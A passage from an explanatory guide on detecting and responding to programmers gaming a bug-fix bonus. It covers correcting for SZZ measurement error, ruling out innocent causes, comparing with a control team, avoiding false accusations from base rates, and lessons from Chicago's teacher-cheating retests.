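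Errors in the algorithm don't necessarily invalidate this comparison. Suppose the manual check shows that SZZ correctly identifies 80% of repairs to the fixer's own recent code and wrongly includes 5% of other repairs. If the true share is x, the measured share is 0.80x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.75x. A measured 15% then means a true share of about 13%, and a measured 35% means 40%, so a measured rise of 20 percentage points understates a true rise of about 27. The errors would matter more if their rates changed between the two periods, for instance because the team reformatted all its code in the month the bonus began.

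The rise could also have innocent causes. The team may have launched a new product, and new code has more faults than old code. But even if programmers had written twice as much code as before, we would expect only about 96 such repairs. A manager may have told people to fix their own mistakes, which would raise the share without adding any bugs. Or programmers may have started to log slips they used to correct silently, which would be padding the count rather than planting bugs.

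Comparing the team with a similar one that has no bonus would help to separate these explanations. If the other team's share rose from 15% to 25% over the same months, something other than the bonus probably caused half of the rise in the bonus team. The firm should also check whether pairs of programmers keep fixing each other's recent code, since two friends could plant bugs for each other to fix while their own figures looked normal.

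### What to do after a positive result

If several checks point to gaming, the firm should stop paying by the count, even if it doesn't yet know who was responsible. It should do this without notice, because programmers who know when the bonus will end can keep gaming it until then. It should also stop using the count in reviews and promotions. If the only problem is bunching, it may be enough to pay the same rate for every item, as *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* recommends for software sales.

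Ending the payments doesn't remove bugs that programmers have planted but not yet "found". Programmers no longer have a financial reason to fix them, and those who own up could lose their jobs. The firm could ask for extra reviews of recently written code and give staff a week to report faults in their own work without being questioned.

The firm should keep collecting the figures after the payments stop, so that it can tell whether the bonus was affecting the work. If the share of repairs made to programmers' own recent code falls from 35% back to about 15%, the bonus was probably responsible. If it stays at 35%, the cause is more likely to be the new product or the way the team assigns its work. GitHub's removal of its streak counter showed in the same way how the counter had affected people's behaviour.

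The firm shouldn't punish anyone on the statistics alone. Suppose 40 honest programmers each have 12 traced fixes, and each fix has a 15% chance of being to the programmer's own recent code. They will average about two such fixes, but each programmer has a 2.4% chance of having five or more, so on average about one of the 40 will look like a cheat by chance.

Chicago's school system used the statistics to decide which classes to retest, then investigated 29 classes based on the results. A software firm could similarly ask an experienced programmer from another team to review the suspicious fixes without knowing who made them. The reviewer can see whether each bug was a natural mistake and whether its author had any reason to touch that line. The firm should then ask the programmer under suspicion for an explanation before deciding anything.

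Whoever runs the scheme should also make it safe for staff to report cheating, because statistical checks will miss some of it. Chicago retested four classes because of anonymous tips, though none had looked suspicious enough for Jacob and Levitt to choose. Reading scores in those four classes fell by 6.8 points, about three times as much as in the classes chosen at random.
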